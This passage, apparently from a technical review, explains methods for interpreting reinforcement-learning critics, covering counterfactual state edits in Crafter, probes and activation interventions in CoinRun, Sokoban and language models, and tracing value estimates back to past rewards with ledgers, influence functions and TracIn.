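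Armstrong and colleagues treated the same ambiguity as a question about the reward function. Their system, ACE, collected images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, but received no rewards there. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. Both fitted the original rewards equally well, so choosing between them required information from outside the training record. A person chose the second after looking at an example image for each. After further training on that function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. An agent trained on the average of the two functions did so in 65.42 per cent.

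### When the actor and critic follow different cues

Koch and colleagues also found a difference between their agents' actors and critics. They changed the wall at the end of the level so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's output peaked at the wall, but the actor walked through it in all 114 tests. An actor heading for the states with the highest value would have stopped there. The actor seems to have learned to move right, while the critic learned to respond to the wall.

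Both habits work equally well in training, because moving right leads to the wall and the coin is beside it. Koch and colleagues suggested earlier that agents learn to run to the end of the level because this is a simple rule for choosing actions. A critic has to estimate how close the agent is to finishing, and the end wall is a good visual sign of that.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* gives a reason to expect such differences. It compared separate actor and critic networks with a shared one in PPO agents trained on Procgen, which includes CoinRun. The separate critic's features held 35 per cent more information about the agent's training level than the shared network's did, and the separate actor's held 20 per cent less. The critic's features also made it easier to tell whether two moments were consecutive, while the actor's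 made it easier to tell which action the agent had taken between them.

In the CoinRun agents that Koch and colleagues tested, the actor and critic shared a network for processing the screen but still responded to different cues. Shared layers can give both outputs the same information, which each may use differently.

### Later work on CoinRun and similar agents

Follow-up work has mostly studied agents' behavior. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let PPO agents in CoinRun ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help consistently improved the agents' performance, but the methods that used an agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had made mistakes. For these methods at least, the network's internal signals gave little early warning that its usual cues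 no longer led to the coin.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which of several matching cues an agent will follow. They trained 108 agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze, some of them with a second goal object in a later stage of training. They then had each agent choose between two objects, in 276 different pairings. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairings not used to calculate the scores.

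Shape tended to guide these choices more than colour, and some shapes did so more than others. An agent that Koch and colleagues trained to find a yellow gem followed colour instead, choosing a yellow star over a red gem. So knowing that two features always occur together, and what kind of features they are, isn't enough to predict which one an agent will follow.

The order of training also mattered, as agents often still preferred features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If critics keep old associations in the same way, a state's value may partly reflect rewards from earlier training that are no longer available. However, Brown and Young measured only the agents' choices, and the permeable wall shows that a critic can respond to a different cue from the one its actor follows.

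## Changing the state to test what a critic expects

A counterfactual test changes one thing in a state while keeping the critic and everything else fixed. Replacing the key in the corridor with bare floor and comparing the critic's outputs was one such test.

Blurring a patch of the screen also changes the input, but it often produces an image that the game could never show. Editing the game's own record of the state, such as by turning a diamond into stone, produces an ordinary-looking scene and makes the change clear. Earlier counterfactual methods mostly explained actions. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), for example, describes a search for the smallest change to a game screen that would make an agent act differently. Naderi and colleagues instead choose the change themselves and measure its effect on the critic's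 value.

### Expected orderings

A change in the critic's output means little without a prediction to compare it with. Naderi and colleagues use the rules of the game to predict which versions of a state should have higher values, and call this prediction an expected ordering. Their test has five steps:

1. Select a set $\mathcal{S}$ of states with some property, such as an agent facing a diamond.
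2. Edit each state $s$ to produce the versions $s_1, \dots, s_m$.
3. Rank the versions from the lowest expected value to the highest.
4. Run the frozen critic on every version, and count a success only if its outputs follow the ranking.
5. Divide the number of successes by the number of states.

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat V(s_1) < \hat V(s_2) < \dots < \hat V(s_m)\right]$$

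A critic with random outputs would match a predicted ranking of all four versions once in 24 tries. Most published tests are easier to pass by chance, because they check only whether the predicted version has the highest value. With four versions, a critic with random outputs would pass one time in four.

### The tests in Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a game where the player gathers materials, makes tools and must eat, drink and sleep to stay healthy. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) rewrote it as Craftax-Classic, which runs up to 250 times as fast and can describe each state in symbols instead of pixels. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) lists the 1,345 numbers in this description, including 1,323 for the nearby map and 12 for the inventory. The rest give the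 agent's health, food, drink, energy and direction, the light level, and whether the agent is asleep. An experimenter can therefore remove a pickaxe by changing one number.

Naderi and colleagues froze a PPO critic after 10 billion steps of training and collected 10,000 new episodes, about 9.4 million steps in total. The agent mined a diamond in 35.0 per cent of the episodes.

For the diamond test, they took the state just before the first diamond in each of these episodes. The agent was facing the diamond and had an iron pickaxe, the only tool that can mine it. They made four versions of each state, with or without the pickaxe, and with every visible diamond either kept or turned into stone. The version with both the pickaxe and the diamonds should have the highest value. They left out 21 states in which the agent had the materials for another iron pickaxe, because without its pickaxe, such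 an agent might seem about to earn two rewards, one for making the tool and one for the diamond.

The iron test had the same design, with a stone pickaxe as the necessary tool. The same precaution removed 3,281 states, a third of the total. The plant test changed a ripe plant, which the agent was about to eat, into an unripe one. The critic's output was on average 0.652 higher for the ripe plant.

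The water test concerned the effect of visible water. Naderi and colleagues took states five steps before the agent drank, set its health $h$ to 2 or 9 and its drink level $d$ to 0 or 9, and kept the visible water or replaced it with grass. The effect of the water is

$$\Delta(h,d) = \hat V(h,d,\text{water}) - \hat V(h,d,\text{no water})$$

They predicted that $\Delta(2,0)$ would be positive and larger than the other three effects, because water matters most to an agent that is both thirsty and close to death. They ran the same test for food, using cows.

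| Test | Prediction | States | Success rate | Random outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | highest with diamond and iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron | highest with iron and stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Plant | higher when ripe | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Water | matters most at low health and low drink | 9,473 | 82.25% | about 23% |
| Food | matters most at low health and low food | 9,692 | 83.24% | about 23% |

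The 23 per cent figure comes from assuming four independent effects, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that the first is both the largest and positive is then $\frac{1}{4}\left(1 - \frac{1}{16}\right) = \frac{15}{64}$.

All five rates are far above chance. In the water test, thirst affected the critic's value more consistently than health did. With health at 2, water raised the value more for a thirsty agent than for one with a full drink level in 98.47 per cent of states. For thirsty agents, water raised the value more at low health than at full health in 85.63 per cent of states.

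The researchers also repeated the collection tests on copies of the critic saved during training. The success rates were noisy at first and rose once the agent began to collect the relevant item. This suggests that the critic learned the orderings from the rewards it received. But all these results come from a single training run, so they don't show how often another PPO critic would learn the same orderings.

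### Why a full inventory lowers the value

The critic's output was high at the start of an episode, fell as the agent collected achievements, and then stayed near zero. The agent has no memory, and its observation doesn't list the achievements it has already collected, so the inventory is the best available substitute. Tools never wear out in the game's source code (Hafner, 2021), so an agent with an iron pickaxe must already have received the reward for making one.

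The inventory swaps described earlier tested whether the critic uses this information. Each pair had one state from a fifth of the way through an episode and one from four fifths of the way through. The late inventory lowered the critic's output in both scenes in 89.06 per cent of the 10,000 pairs, or 89.96 per cent without the 100 pairs whose inventories were identical. If the outputs were random, this would happen in 25 per cent of pairs, or 50 per cent if an inventory always had the same effect in both scenes.

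The researchers call this a heuristic, but an accurate critic should do the same. The swaps don't show that the critic tracks which achievements remain, because a late inventory could also lower the value by indicating that the episode will soon end.

Many episodes did end early, in the lava deaths described above. The agent died this way in 78.0 per cent of episodes in which it had mined a diamond and in 64.2 per cent of the others. Just before entering the lava, it had full health in 57.2 per cent of cases, but its food, drink or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2 per cent. Naderi and colleagues explain that an agent with full health and no achievements left can gain reward only by losing health and recovering it. Losing a point now and regaining it 20 steps later is worth $-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{20} \approx -0.018$, while dying in lava carries no penalty.

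Falling into lava goes unpenalized only in the version they used. According to Hafner, falling into lava in the original game reduces health to zero, and each lost health point gives a reward of −0.1, so an agent with full health would lose 0.9 in reward. Matthews and colleagues list differences in creatures and world generation between the two versions, but not this one.

The explanation fits the critic's mostly negative outputs before these deaths, but Naderi and colleagues don't report editing those states. If expected hunger made the outputs negative, refilling the agent's food, drink and energy should raise those outputs.

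### Evidence that the critic tracks remaining reward

The researchers take the diamond result as strong evidence that the critic has learned when a diamond is collectable. It does rule out a critic that responds only to the diamond, since removing the pickaxe would then make no difference. But a critic could also pass by adding a fixed amount for each object. The table compares such a critic with one that estimates the remaining reward, using invented numbers:

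| Version of the state | Fixed amounts | Remaining reward |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond and pickaxe | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Diamond only | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Pickaxe only | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Both critics have their highest output on the first version, so both pass. The pickaxe always adds 0.1 to the first critic's output. It adds 0.6 to the second critic's output when there is a diamond and subtracts 0.2 when there isn't.

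A critic that assigns each item a fixed value can't produce this reversal, but one that tracks remaining reward should. Away from diamonds, a pickaxe mainly indicates that the agent has already received a reward. Beside a diamond, it also means the agent can soon earn another. The reversal is therefore evidence that the critic hasn't simply learned "tools are good" or "tools are bad".

The Crafter results suggest such a reversal but do not fully establish it. In states beside a diamond, the pickaxe raised the output at least 95.61 per cent of the time, and late inventories usually lowered it elsewhere. However, a late inventory differs from an early one in many items. In one example, the researchers added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe in turn, and the output generally fell. They give no success rate for the most relevant comparison, between states with an iron pickaxe but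 no diamond and states with neither.

We could test more directly whether the critic tracks remaining reward by putting a diamond in the agent's inventory while it faces another one with an iron pickaxe. No recipe in Crafter uses up diamonds, so the one in its inventory would mean that the agent had already received the diamond reward. If the critic tracks remaining reward, its output should fall by about 1, but if it has learned only that facing a diamond with a pickaxe precedes a reward, its output should hardly change.

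Naderi and colleagues also conclude that the critic contains an implicit model of the game's world. The collection tests are weak evidence for this because the agent was always one action away from the reward. A critic could pass them by recognizing what the game looks like just before a reward, without representing how the agent's actions change the world.

### Could the edited states occur in play?

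Some of the edited states can occur in ordinary play, such as when an agent reaches a diamond before it has made an iron pickaxe. But a swap can also create a state that no sequence of actions could produce. For example, a late scene may include a furnace, which the agent can build only from stone, and mining stone requires a wood pickaxe. The agent could not be in that scene with an early inventory that has no pickaxe.

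Critics can be unreliable in states that normal play can't reach. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) made small changes to the game Amidar, such as filling in one extra line on the board before play began. Their agent, which learned action values, always overestimated the value of the resulting states. In normal play, its errors were small, and its estimates were too high about as often as too low.

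The inventory swap guards well against this problem because the edit should raise the state's value in the late scene and lower it in the early scene. A general tendency to overvalue or undervalue edited states would push toward the expected result in one scene and away from it in the other.

The diamond, iron and plant tests lack this protection, because the unedited state was always the one that should have the highest value. A critic whose output fell whenever a scene looked unfamiliar would pass all three. The Amidar agent erred in the opposite direction, which would make the tests harder to pass, but it used a different algorithm in a different game. Adding a pickaxe to real states in which the agent faces a diamond without one would show whether the critic responds to the pickaxe or to the unfamiliarity of the edited scene.

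An edit can also change more than the experimenter intends, which Atrey and colleagues call a fat-hand intervention. Removing the iron pickaxe makes the diamond impossible to mine, but it also makes it look as if the agent can still earn the reward for making the pickaxe. Stone isn't a neutral replacement for a diamond either, since the agent can mine it.

### When the expected ordering is wrong

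A test can fail without the critic being wrong. Naderi and colleagues report that a state with visible stone usually had a lower value when the agent had the wood pickaxe needed to mine it than when the agent didn't. They treat this as a limitation of their method, because stone is so common that the inventory's effect outweighs it.

The critic may have been right to give the state with the pickaxe a lower value. Suppose an agent has never made a wood pickaxe or mined stone, but has wood and a table nearby. It can soon earn a reward of 1 for making the pickaxe and another 1 for mining stone. An agent that already has the pickaxe can earn only the second reward, so its state should have the lower value. To find out whether the critic or the expected ranking is wrong, the experimenter could run the agent from both versions of the state and compare the actual returns.

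### Orderings and the point of payment

Even a perfect success rate wouldn't show which event gives the reward. Suppose Crafter rewarded the agent for stepping onto the tile where the diamond had been, instead of for mining the diamond. If the agent always took that step right after mining, the reward would arrive one step later and contribute 0.99 to the value instead of 1. The version with the diamond and the pickaxe would still have the highest value.

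Comparing the critic's outputs before and after mining could distinguish the two games. If mining gives the reward, an accurate critic's output should fall by about 1 as soon as the agent has the diamond. If the next step gives the reward, the output should stay high until the agent has taken that step. This is the same implied reward calculation as before, so it requires the sizes of the critic's outputs, not just their order.

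## Reading expected outcomes from a critic's hidden layers

We can also check whether a critic represents which reward is coming by looking at its hidden layers, which lie between its input and output. Each hidden layer turns the state into a list of numbers called activations, which may identify the coming reward even though the output doesn't.

The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a frozen network. If $h(s)$ is the list of activations for state $s$, the probe's prediction is

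$$p(s) = \sigma\left(u \cdot h(s) + c\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts only the weights $u$ and the constant $c$. The probe is deliberately simple because a large network trained on the same activations might compute the answer itself, while a weighted sum can do little more than read what the layer already contains.

### A probe for two rewards of equal value

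Take the fork with the red room and the blue room, where either room gives a reward of 1. Suppose the agent trains on many such levels, and in each one a wall blocks the way to one of the rooms. We could then test the critic as follows:

1. Freeze the agent and the critic, run the agent through many levels, and label each state with the room that the agent goes on to reach.
2. Keep pairs of states, one leading to each room, that are equally far from the reward and have nearly the same critic output.
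3. Train a probe to predict the room from a hidden layer, using some of the levels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the other levels, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

The matching in step 2 is essential. If the red room gave a reward of 2, a probe could identify the room from the size of the value alone. Among matched states, the room can't be predicted from the critic's output, so a probe that beats 50 per cent must be using other information in the layer.

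### Controls

The critic's input includes the wall, so a probe might identify the room from the input alone. We therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw input and compare the two probes' accuracy.

*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) shows how much such a baseline can matter. The researchers probed policies, not critics, for the gradient of the optimal value with respect to each physical quantity, in a task that involved steadying an oscillating system from partial measurements. In policies trained on reward alone, the hidden states explained between 73 and 91 per cent of the variation in the gradient, depending on the type of network. A linear model given only the system's true state explained 87 per cent, and only one of the six network types clearly beat this baseline. When the researchers also trained the policies' hidden states to match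 the critic's gradient, five of the six did. Like gradient maps, even a successful probe of this kind would answer only the input question.

Another check is a control task. We give every position in the level a random label, "red" or "blue", and train a probe to predict these labels instead of the real ones. The network wasn't trained on the random labels, so a probe that predicts them well is flexible enough to memorize labels, and its success on the real ones is weaker evidence that the network represents them.

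Testing on separate levels guards against a different kind of memorization. Neighbouring moments in an episode look almost the same, so a probe tested on its training levels could recognize the level and recall which room was open.

The choice of training labels also matters. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on the same hidden states of a language model that solves mathematics problems. They used each probe to compare failed attempts that one step had made unrecoverable with failed attempts that were still recoverable at the end. One probe scored the unrecoverable attempt higher 76 per cent of the time, and the other only 40 per cent. The probes differed in their labels and other training details, so the activations alone did not determine the ranking.

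For the last control, we add a multiple of $u$ to the activations, which pushes them from "blue" towards "red", and let the rest of the network run as usual. For comparison, we make an equally large change in a random direction.

But in our design both rooms are worth the same, so even a critic that used the expected room should give the same output after the change. The levels need a feature that makes the rooms' values differ, such as a red lamp that doubles the reward in the red room when lit. We train the probe with the lamp off and intervene with it on. With a discount factor of 0.9, changing the expected room from "blue" to "red" at the fork should raise the critic's output from 0.9 to 1.8.

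### Why a readable outcome may not affect the value

A critic usually computes its output as a weighted sum of its last hidden layer:

$$\hat V = w \cdot h + b$$

If we move $h$ a distance $\delta$ along a direction $u$ of length 1, the output changes by

$$\left[w \cdot (h + \delta u) + b\right] - \left[w \cdot h + b\right] = \delta\,(w \cdot u)$$

When $u$ is at right angles to $w$, this is 0 for any $\delta$. For example, suppose the last layer has two activations, with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$. The activations are $(0.9, 1)$ when the agent is heading for the red room and $(0.9, -1)$ when it is heading for the blue one. The second activation identifies the room perfectly, but the output is 0.9 in both cases and would still be 0.9 if we changed the second activation to 100.

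This always happens when we compare states of exactly equal value. If the outputs are the same, then $w \cdot h_{\text{red}} = w \cdot h_{\text{blue}}$, and so

$$w \cdot (h_{\text{red}} - h_{\text{blue}}) = 0$$

In the last layer, the difference between the two states is orthogonal to $w$, so it doesn't affect the output. A probe of this layer could identify the room with 100 per cent accuracy even though the room has no effect on the value from there on.

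A careless intervention could wrongly suggest that the output depends on the room. The direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ also separates the rooms, since $u \cdot h$ is 1.34 for red and −0.26 for blue, and moving one unit along it raises the output by 0.6. But the whole rise comes from the first activation, which is the same for both rooms. If we set the first component of $u$ to zero, the probe separates the rooms just as well, but moving along $u$ no longer changes the output.

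The lamp test can't succeed in the last layer either, because a given change in $h$ there has the same effect on the value in every state, whether or not the lamp is lit. The test has to be done in an earlier layer, where the network can still combine information about the room and the lamp.

When the actor and critic share layers, as in the CoinRun agents, a probe may decode the room from them only because the actor needs that information to move in an open direction.

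A critic with its own network may not represent the room. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* describes the most compressed representation that still allows perfect value predictions, which has one code for each possible value. In its example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line, and the value depends on how many parts are left. The compressed critic encodes that number but not whether the current part is defective, which is information the actor needs. Such a critic would also merge the red and blue rooms, unlike a critic built from successor features with a separate prediction for each room.

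Trained critics are less compressed than this, so the probe is worth trying. But even if it scored 50 per cent, the value could still have a particular source, because an accurate value represents future reward however the critic calculates it.

### The same experiment in people

No published study appears to have taken states of equal value and probed a critic for which reward each one leads to. Neuroscientists have done a similar experiment with people. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Expectation-Guided Decision-Making* describes a study that used a sweet and a savoury food odour, chosen so that each participant found them equally pleasant. Participants learned which symbol predicted which odour, then saw the symbols while in a brain scanner. Activity in the lateral part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, differed according to which odour they expected. Activity in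 the medial part reflected how pleasant the odour was, regardless of which one it was.

*Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices* reports that activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex before a choice was also biased towards the reward the person then chose. This is a correlation, since the researchers recorded the activity but did not alter it. In an artificial network, we can record the activity and also alter it.

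### Plans in Sokoban agents

The closest work on game-playing agents concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed an agent's recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next. For each square of the board, the probes predicted which way a box would next leave it, if at all, and from which direction the agent would next enter it.

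Each probe used only the 32 activations for its own square. On levels it hadn't trained on, it did far better than a probe of the raw board. The researchers then added the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts for the agent's own route and 56 to 81 per cent for a box's route. Random directions of similar size worked in 28 to 34 per cent of attempts for the agent's route and 4 to 32 per cent for a box's.

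*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on harder levels. The agent's actor and critic shared everything except their final outputs. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both false alarms and missed cases. The other columns give the percentage of interventions that changed the agent's action as intended. The best-case figures count a success if any of the alternatives worked without obviously ruining the puzzle.

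| Probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that worked, average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target gets a box next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The last row is closest to our question because putting a box on any target earns the same reward of 1. The probe could partly decode which target came next, but changing that information rarely changed what the agent did. However, the states were not matched for value, and the test measured the agent's actions, not the critic's output.

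A network may use information even when an intervention on it has little effect. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that individual channels in the same network store the planned moves, which let the researchers read the plan without a probe. Directly changing the channels for the agent's moves worked in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for the earlier probe, so much of the earlier failure came from the probe's direction. The plan also matters to performance. Erasing the memory in the 59 channels that hold it reduced the agent's success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37.

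In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained probes to predict the critic's own output. Probes with access to a whole layer explained 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of the variation in that output. The researchers think the probes were indirectly counting the squares the agent was going to step on. Each step lowers the total reward by 0.1, so this number almost determines the value. They also looked for signs that the network stored separate values for different plans, and found none.

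If the critic uses the planned route, forcing the network to plan a longer one should lower the critic's output by about 0.1 per extra step, before discounting. Both teams judged their interventions by the agent's moves, so this prediction is untested. Testing it would directly show whether a critic's value depends on the future that its hidden layers represent.

### A hidden state known in advance

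In Sokoban, researchers had to guess what the network might represent. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) instead uses tasks with a known hidden state. The agent sees a string of symbols, some of which it chooses and some of which are random. Each symbol moves a hidden machine from one state to another, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. In one task, the agent has to finish with an even number of 1s in the string. It never sees the machine's state but could work it out from the symbols.

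Allchin probed the policy for this state and, as a control, trained a network of the same design directly to report it. That network learned to do so, which shows that the design can represent the state. When a probe of the policy failed, there must therefore have been another reason.

In 103 randomly generated machines, no symbol ever merges two states, so the agent can never safely forget the past. For these machines, 86 policies fell below the probe's threshold for having learned the state, as did 20 of the 50 policies for other machines. Most of these 106 policies also earned little reward, and only 2 came within 15 per cent of the best possible score.

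The opposite also occurred in one task, where the probe's accuracy was 62 percentage points above always guessing the most common state, but the policy earned only 41 per cent of the best possible reward. In a similar task, Allchin trained the policy five times from different starting weights and changed the activations along the probe's direction. The action changed as predicted in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for a random direction of the same size. In two of the five policies, the probe's direction did no better than the random one. The same task and training method can therefore produce one policy that responds to a readable state and another that apparently doesn't, so a result for one critic may not hold for another.

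### Value in language models

Two studies from 2026 looked for value inside language models. These models have no critic, so the value estimates came from probes. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small two-layer network as a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its final answer would be correct. The probe worked about as well with activations from fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons, which they call value neurons.

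They then set the top 1 per cent of these neurons to zero, one layer at a time, and tested the model on mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent across four layers. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6 per cent. In a further test, zeroing the top neurons harmed performance greatly on reasoning problems but only slightly on factual questions.

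This shows that the model's reasoning depends on these neurons, but not that it does so because they represent value. Removing something essential to arithmetic would also lower the score. Xu and colleagues warn that the neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and call their causal evidence preliminary. The task also had only one reward, for a correct answer, so the probe could show how much reward to expect but not which reward.

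*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared what a probe could read from a model with what the model did. Three language models moved around a small grid with obstacles or shopped on a simulated website. On the grid, a linear probe predicted how close each possible move would bring the model to the goal, given what the model had seen so far. In 34 to 58 per cent of situations, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2 per cent.

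The activations also contained an accurate map of what the model had seen, and the researchers had calculated the correct values from that map. The probe may have picked up information from which the values can be calculated, rather than an evaluation the model had made and then ignored. However, the probe did better than a simple rule based on straight-line distance along the grid, especially where the model had to go around an obstacle.

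Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the model's choices. This can happen even when the network uses the information the probe reads. Suppose a critic has one activation equal to $e + g$ and another equal to $g$, where $e$ is 1 if a chest lies ahead and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is the agent's health. Projecting onto the direction $(1, -1)$ gives $e$ exactly, because $(e + g) - g = e$. If the critic's output is the sum of the two activations, $e + 2g$, then the chest adds 1 to the value. But pushing the activations along $(1, -1)$ raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, so the output doesn't change and we would wrongly conclude that the chest has no effect.

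A better direction here is $(1, 0)$, which is how the activations change when a chest appears. Luo and colleagues took this approach, measuring how activations differed between situations with different values, such as the same grid with a cell blocked or free, and using those differences to steer the model. This shifted its choices more consistently, mainly in later layers, while shuffled and random directions of the same size did not. On 100 new grids, steering towards the moves that the probe preferred raised the three models' success rates from 14 to 30, 58 to 64 and 59 to 68 per cent.

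The equivalent for a critic would be to record its activations before and after moving the wall from one corridor to the other, and to use the average difference for the lamp test. Moving the wall would change both its position and the expected room, so the test would also need levels where a wall moves without changing where the agent goes.

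## Tracing a value to the training data that produced it

Probes, edits and maps examine a finished critic, but tracing a value to its training data requires a record of training. With a log of every update, we can change one event, rerun training and see how the value changes. If the critic is a table, we can also calculate exactly which past rewards make up a value.

### A ledger of past rewards

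Suppose we have a fixed list of transitions and the critic learns from them in order. Rearranging the temporal-difference update gives

$$\hat V(S_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\hat V(S_t) + \alpha\gamma\,\hat V(S_{t+1}) + \alpha R_{t+1}$$

The new value is a weighted sum of two old values and one reward. If the table starts at zero, every value is therefore a weighted sum of past rewards. The weights depend on the order of the transitions, the step size and the discount factor, but not on the sizes of the rewards. Writing $L(s,i)$ for the weight of the reward $R_i$ in the value of $s$,

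$$\hat V(s) = \sum_i L(s,i)\,R_i$$

We update the weights by the same rule as the values, but with a 1 in place of the reward just received and a 0 in place of every other reward. We can keep them in a second table, called a reward ledger. Like a belief map, the ledger is recorded during training, but it has an entry for each reward, identified by when it was received, instead of each state.

In the corridor with the key and the chest, let the step size be 0.5. In each of three episodes, the critic updates A, K and C in that order:

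| After episode | A | K | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10125 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

The value of A, 0.10125, is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.225$. The 0.225 at K was $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5$, and the last 0.5 was half of the chest's first reward. So all of A's value comes from the chest reward in the first episode. The second and third rewards have raised C, and the second has also raised K, but neither has affected A yet. After a fourth episode, A would be worth 0.253125, with 60 per cent from the first reward and 40 per cent from the second.

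A full ledger needs an entry for every pair of a state and a reward. Explaining a single value takes less work if we go backwards through the log. We start by giving A a weight of 1 and every other state a weight of 0. At each update of a state with weight $u$, we credit the reward with $\alpha u$, add $\alpha\gamma u$ to the weight of the next state, and leave the updated state with $(1-\alpha)u$. Going back from the end, we reach the third step from A to K, which gives K a weight of 0.45. The second step from K to C gives C a weight of $0.45 \times 0.45 = 0.2025$. We then credit the first chest payment with $0.5 \times 0.2025 = 0.10125$. Every other update of a state with nonzero weight had a reward of 0.

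In Q-learning, changing a reward can change which action has the highest value in the next state. The weights then change too, so the sum is exact only for the rewards the agent actually received.

### Three answers for the same value

Researchers more often use two other methods to trace a model to its training data. A gradient-based score measures how far each update moved the output. Leave-one-out deletes an example and repeats the training. The three methods disagree about the 0.10125 at A:

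| Method | What gets the credit |
|---|---|
| Gradient-based score | the third episode's step from A to K |
| Leave-one-out | the first chest payment, the second episode's step from K to C and the third episode's step from A to K, with 0.10125 each |
| Setting one reward to zero | the first chest payment |

The gradient-based score picks out the only update that changed A, but that step gave no reward. Leave-one-out finds three updates, because removing any one of them would leave A's value at 0. But their effects add up to 0.30375, three times the actual value. Only setting rewards to zero one at a time both finds the reward responsible and gives the right total, because it measures how much each reward contributed to the value.

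Deleting an update and setting its reward to zero can have different effects, even when the update contains a real payment. After four episodes, the second chest payment contributes 0.10125 to A, but deleting the whole update lowers A by only 0.050625. Deleting the update leaves C at 0.5 after the second episode, whereas setting the reward to zero makes the critic learn from an apparently empty chest, which lowers C to 0.25.

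The ledger also misses experiences that change a value without giving any reward. If the chest really is empty in some later episode, the value of C halves, but the ledger gives that event no share because it gave no reward. Leave-one-out would detect its effect. Leave-one-out is therefore better for finding which experiences changed a value, though the ledger is better for finding which rewards the value contains.

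### Influence functions and TracIn

Retraining a large network once for every example is too expensive, so most methods estimate the effect of an example from gradients. Influence functions, which come from statistics, assume that training has reached the lowest total loss on a fixed set of examples. Removing an example $z$ then changes the critic's output by about

$$\hat V_{-z}(s) - \hat V(s) \approx \nabla \hat V(s)^{\mathsf T} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

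Here $\ell(z)$ is the loss on that example, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The inverse of $H$ accounts for how the other examples affect the location of the new minimum.

A critic that bootstraps doesn't meet this assumption, because its training targets move as its own values change. Even after its values settle, removing an example may be the wrong test. Suppose the log contains many identical trips through the corridor and the table has reached 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Every temporal-difference error is 0, so every gradient is 0 and no transition has any influence. This is correct, since removing one transition leaves others that support the same values. But setting one of the $n$ chest rewards to zero lowers the average reward by $1/n$ and the value of A by $0.81/n$, so the $n$ rewards together account for all of A's value.

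TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the training run instead of assuming that it has reached a minimum. For each gradient step that used an example, it estimates how far the step moved the output, and then adds up these changes. For a critic trained on half the squared temporal-difference error, with the target held fixed during each step, the score of one transition is

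$$\alpha\,\delta_t\,k_t(s), \qquad k_t(s) = \nabla \hat V(s)\cdot\nabla \hat V(S_t)$$

The factor $k_t(s)$ measures how strongly an update for $S_t$ also moves the output for $s$. In a table it is 1 if $S_t = s$ and 0 otherwise, so only the step from A to K got credit. In a network, transitions from similar states get credit too.

### Why the trace has to be recursive

Writing out the temporal-difference error splits this score into two parts:

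$$\alpha\,k_t(s)\,R_{t+1} \;+\; \alpha\,k_t(s)\left[\gamma \hat V(S_{t+1}) - \hat V(S_t)\right]$$

The left part is the reward that arrived on this step. The right part contains the critic's own estimates, which carry rewards from earlier updates. To find those rewards, we have to split the updates behind these estimates in the same way, and then the updates behind those. The ledger does this automatically:

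$$L(s,i) \leftarrow L(s,i) + \alpha\,k_t(s)\left[\mathbf{1}_{i=t+1} + \gamma L(S_{t+1},i) - L(S_t,i)\right]$$

As with belief maps, the tracing is exact if the value is a linear function of fixed features and the weights start at zero. In a deep network it is approximate, because changing an early reward would also change the later gradients, and because part of the output comes from the random starting weights rather than from any reward.

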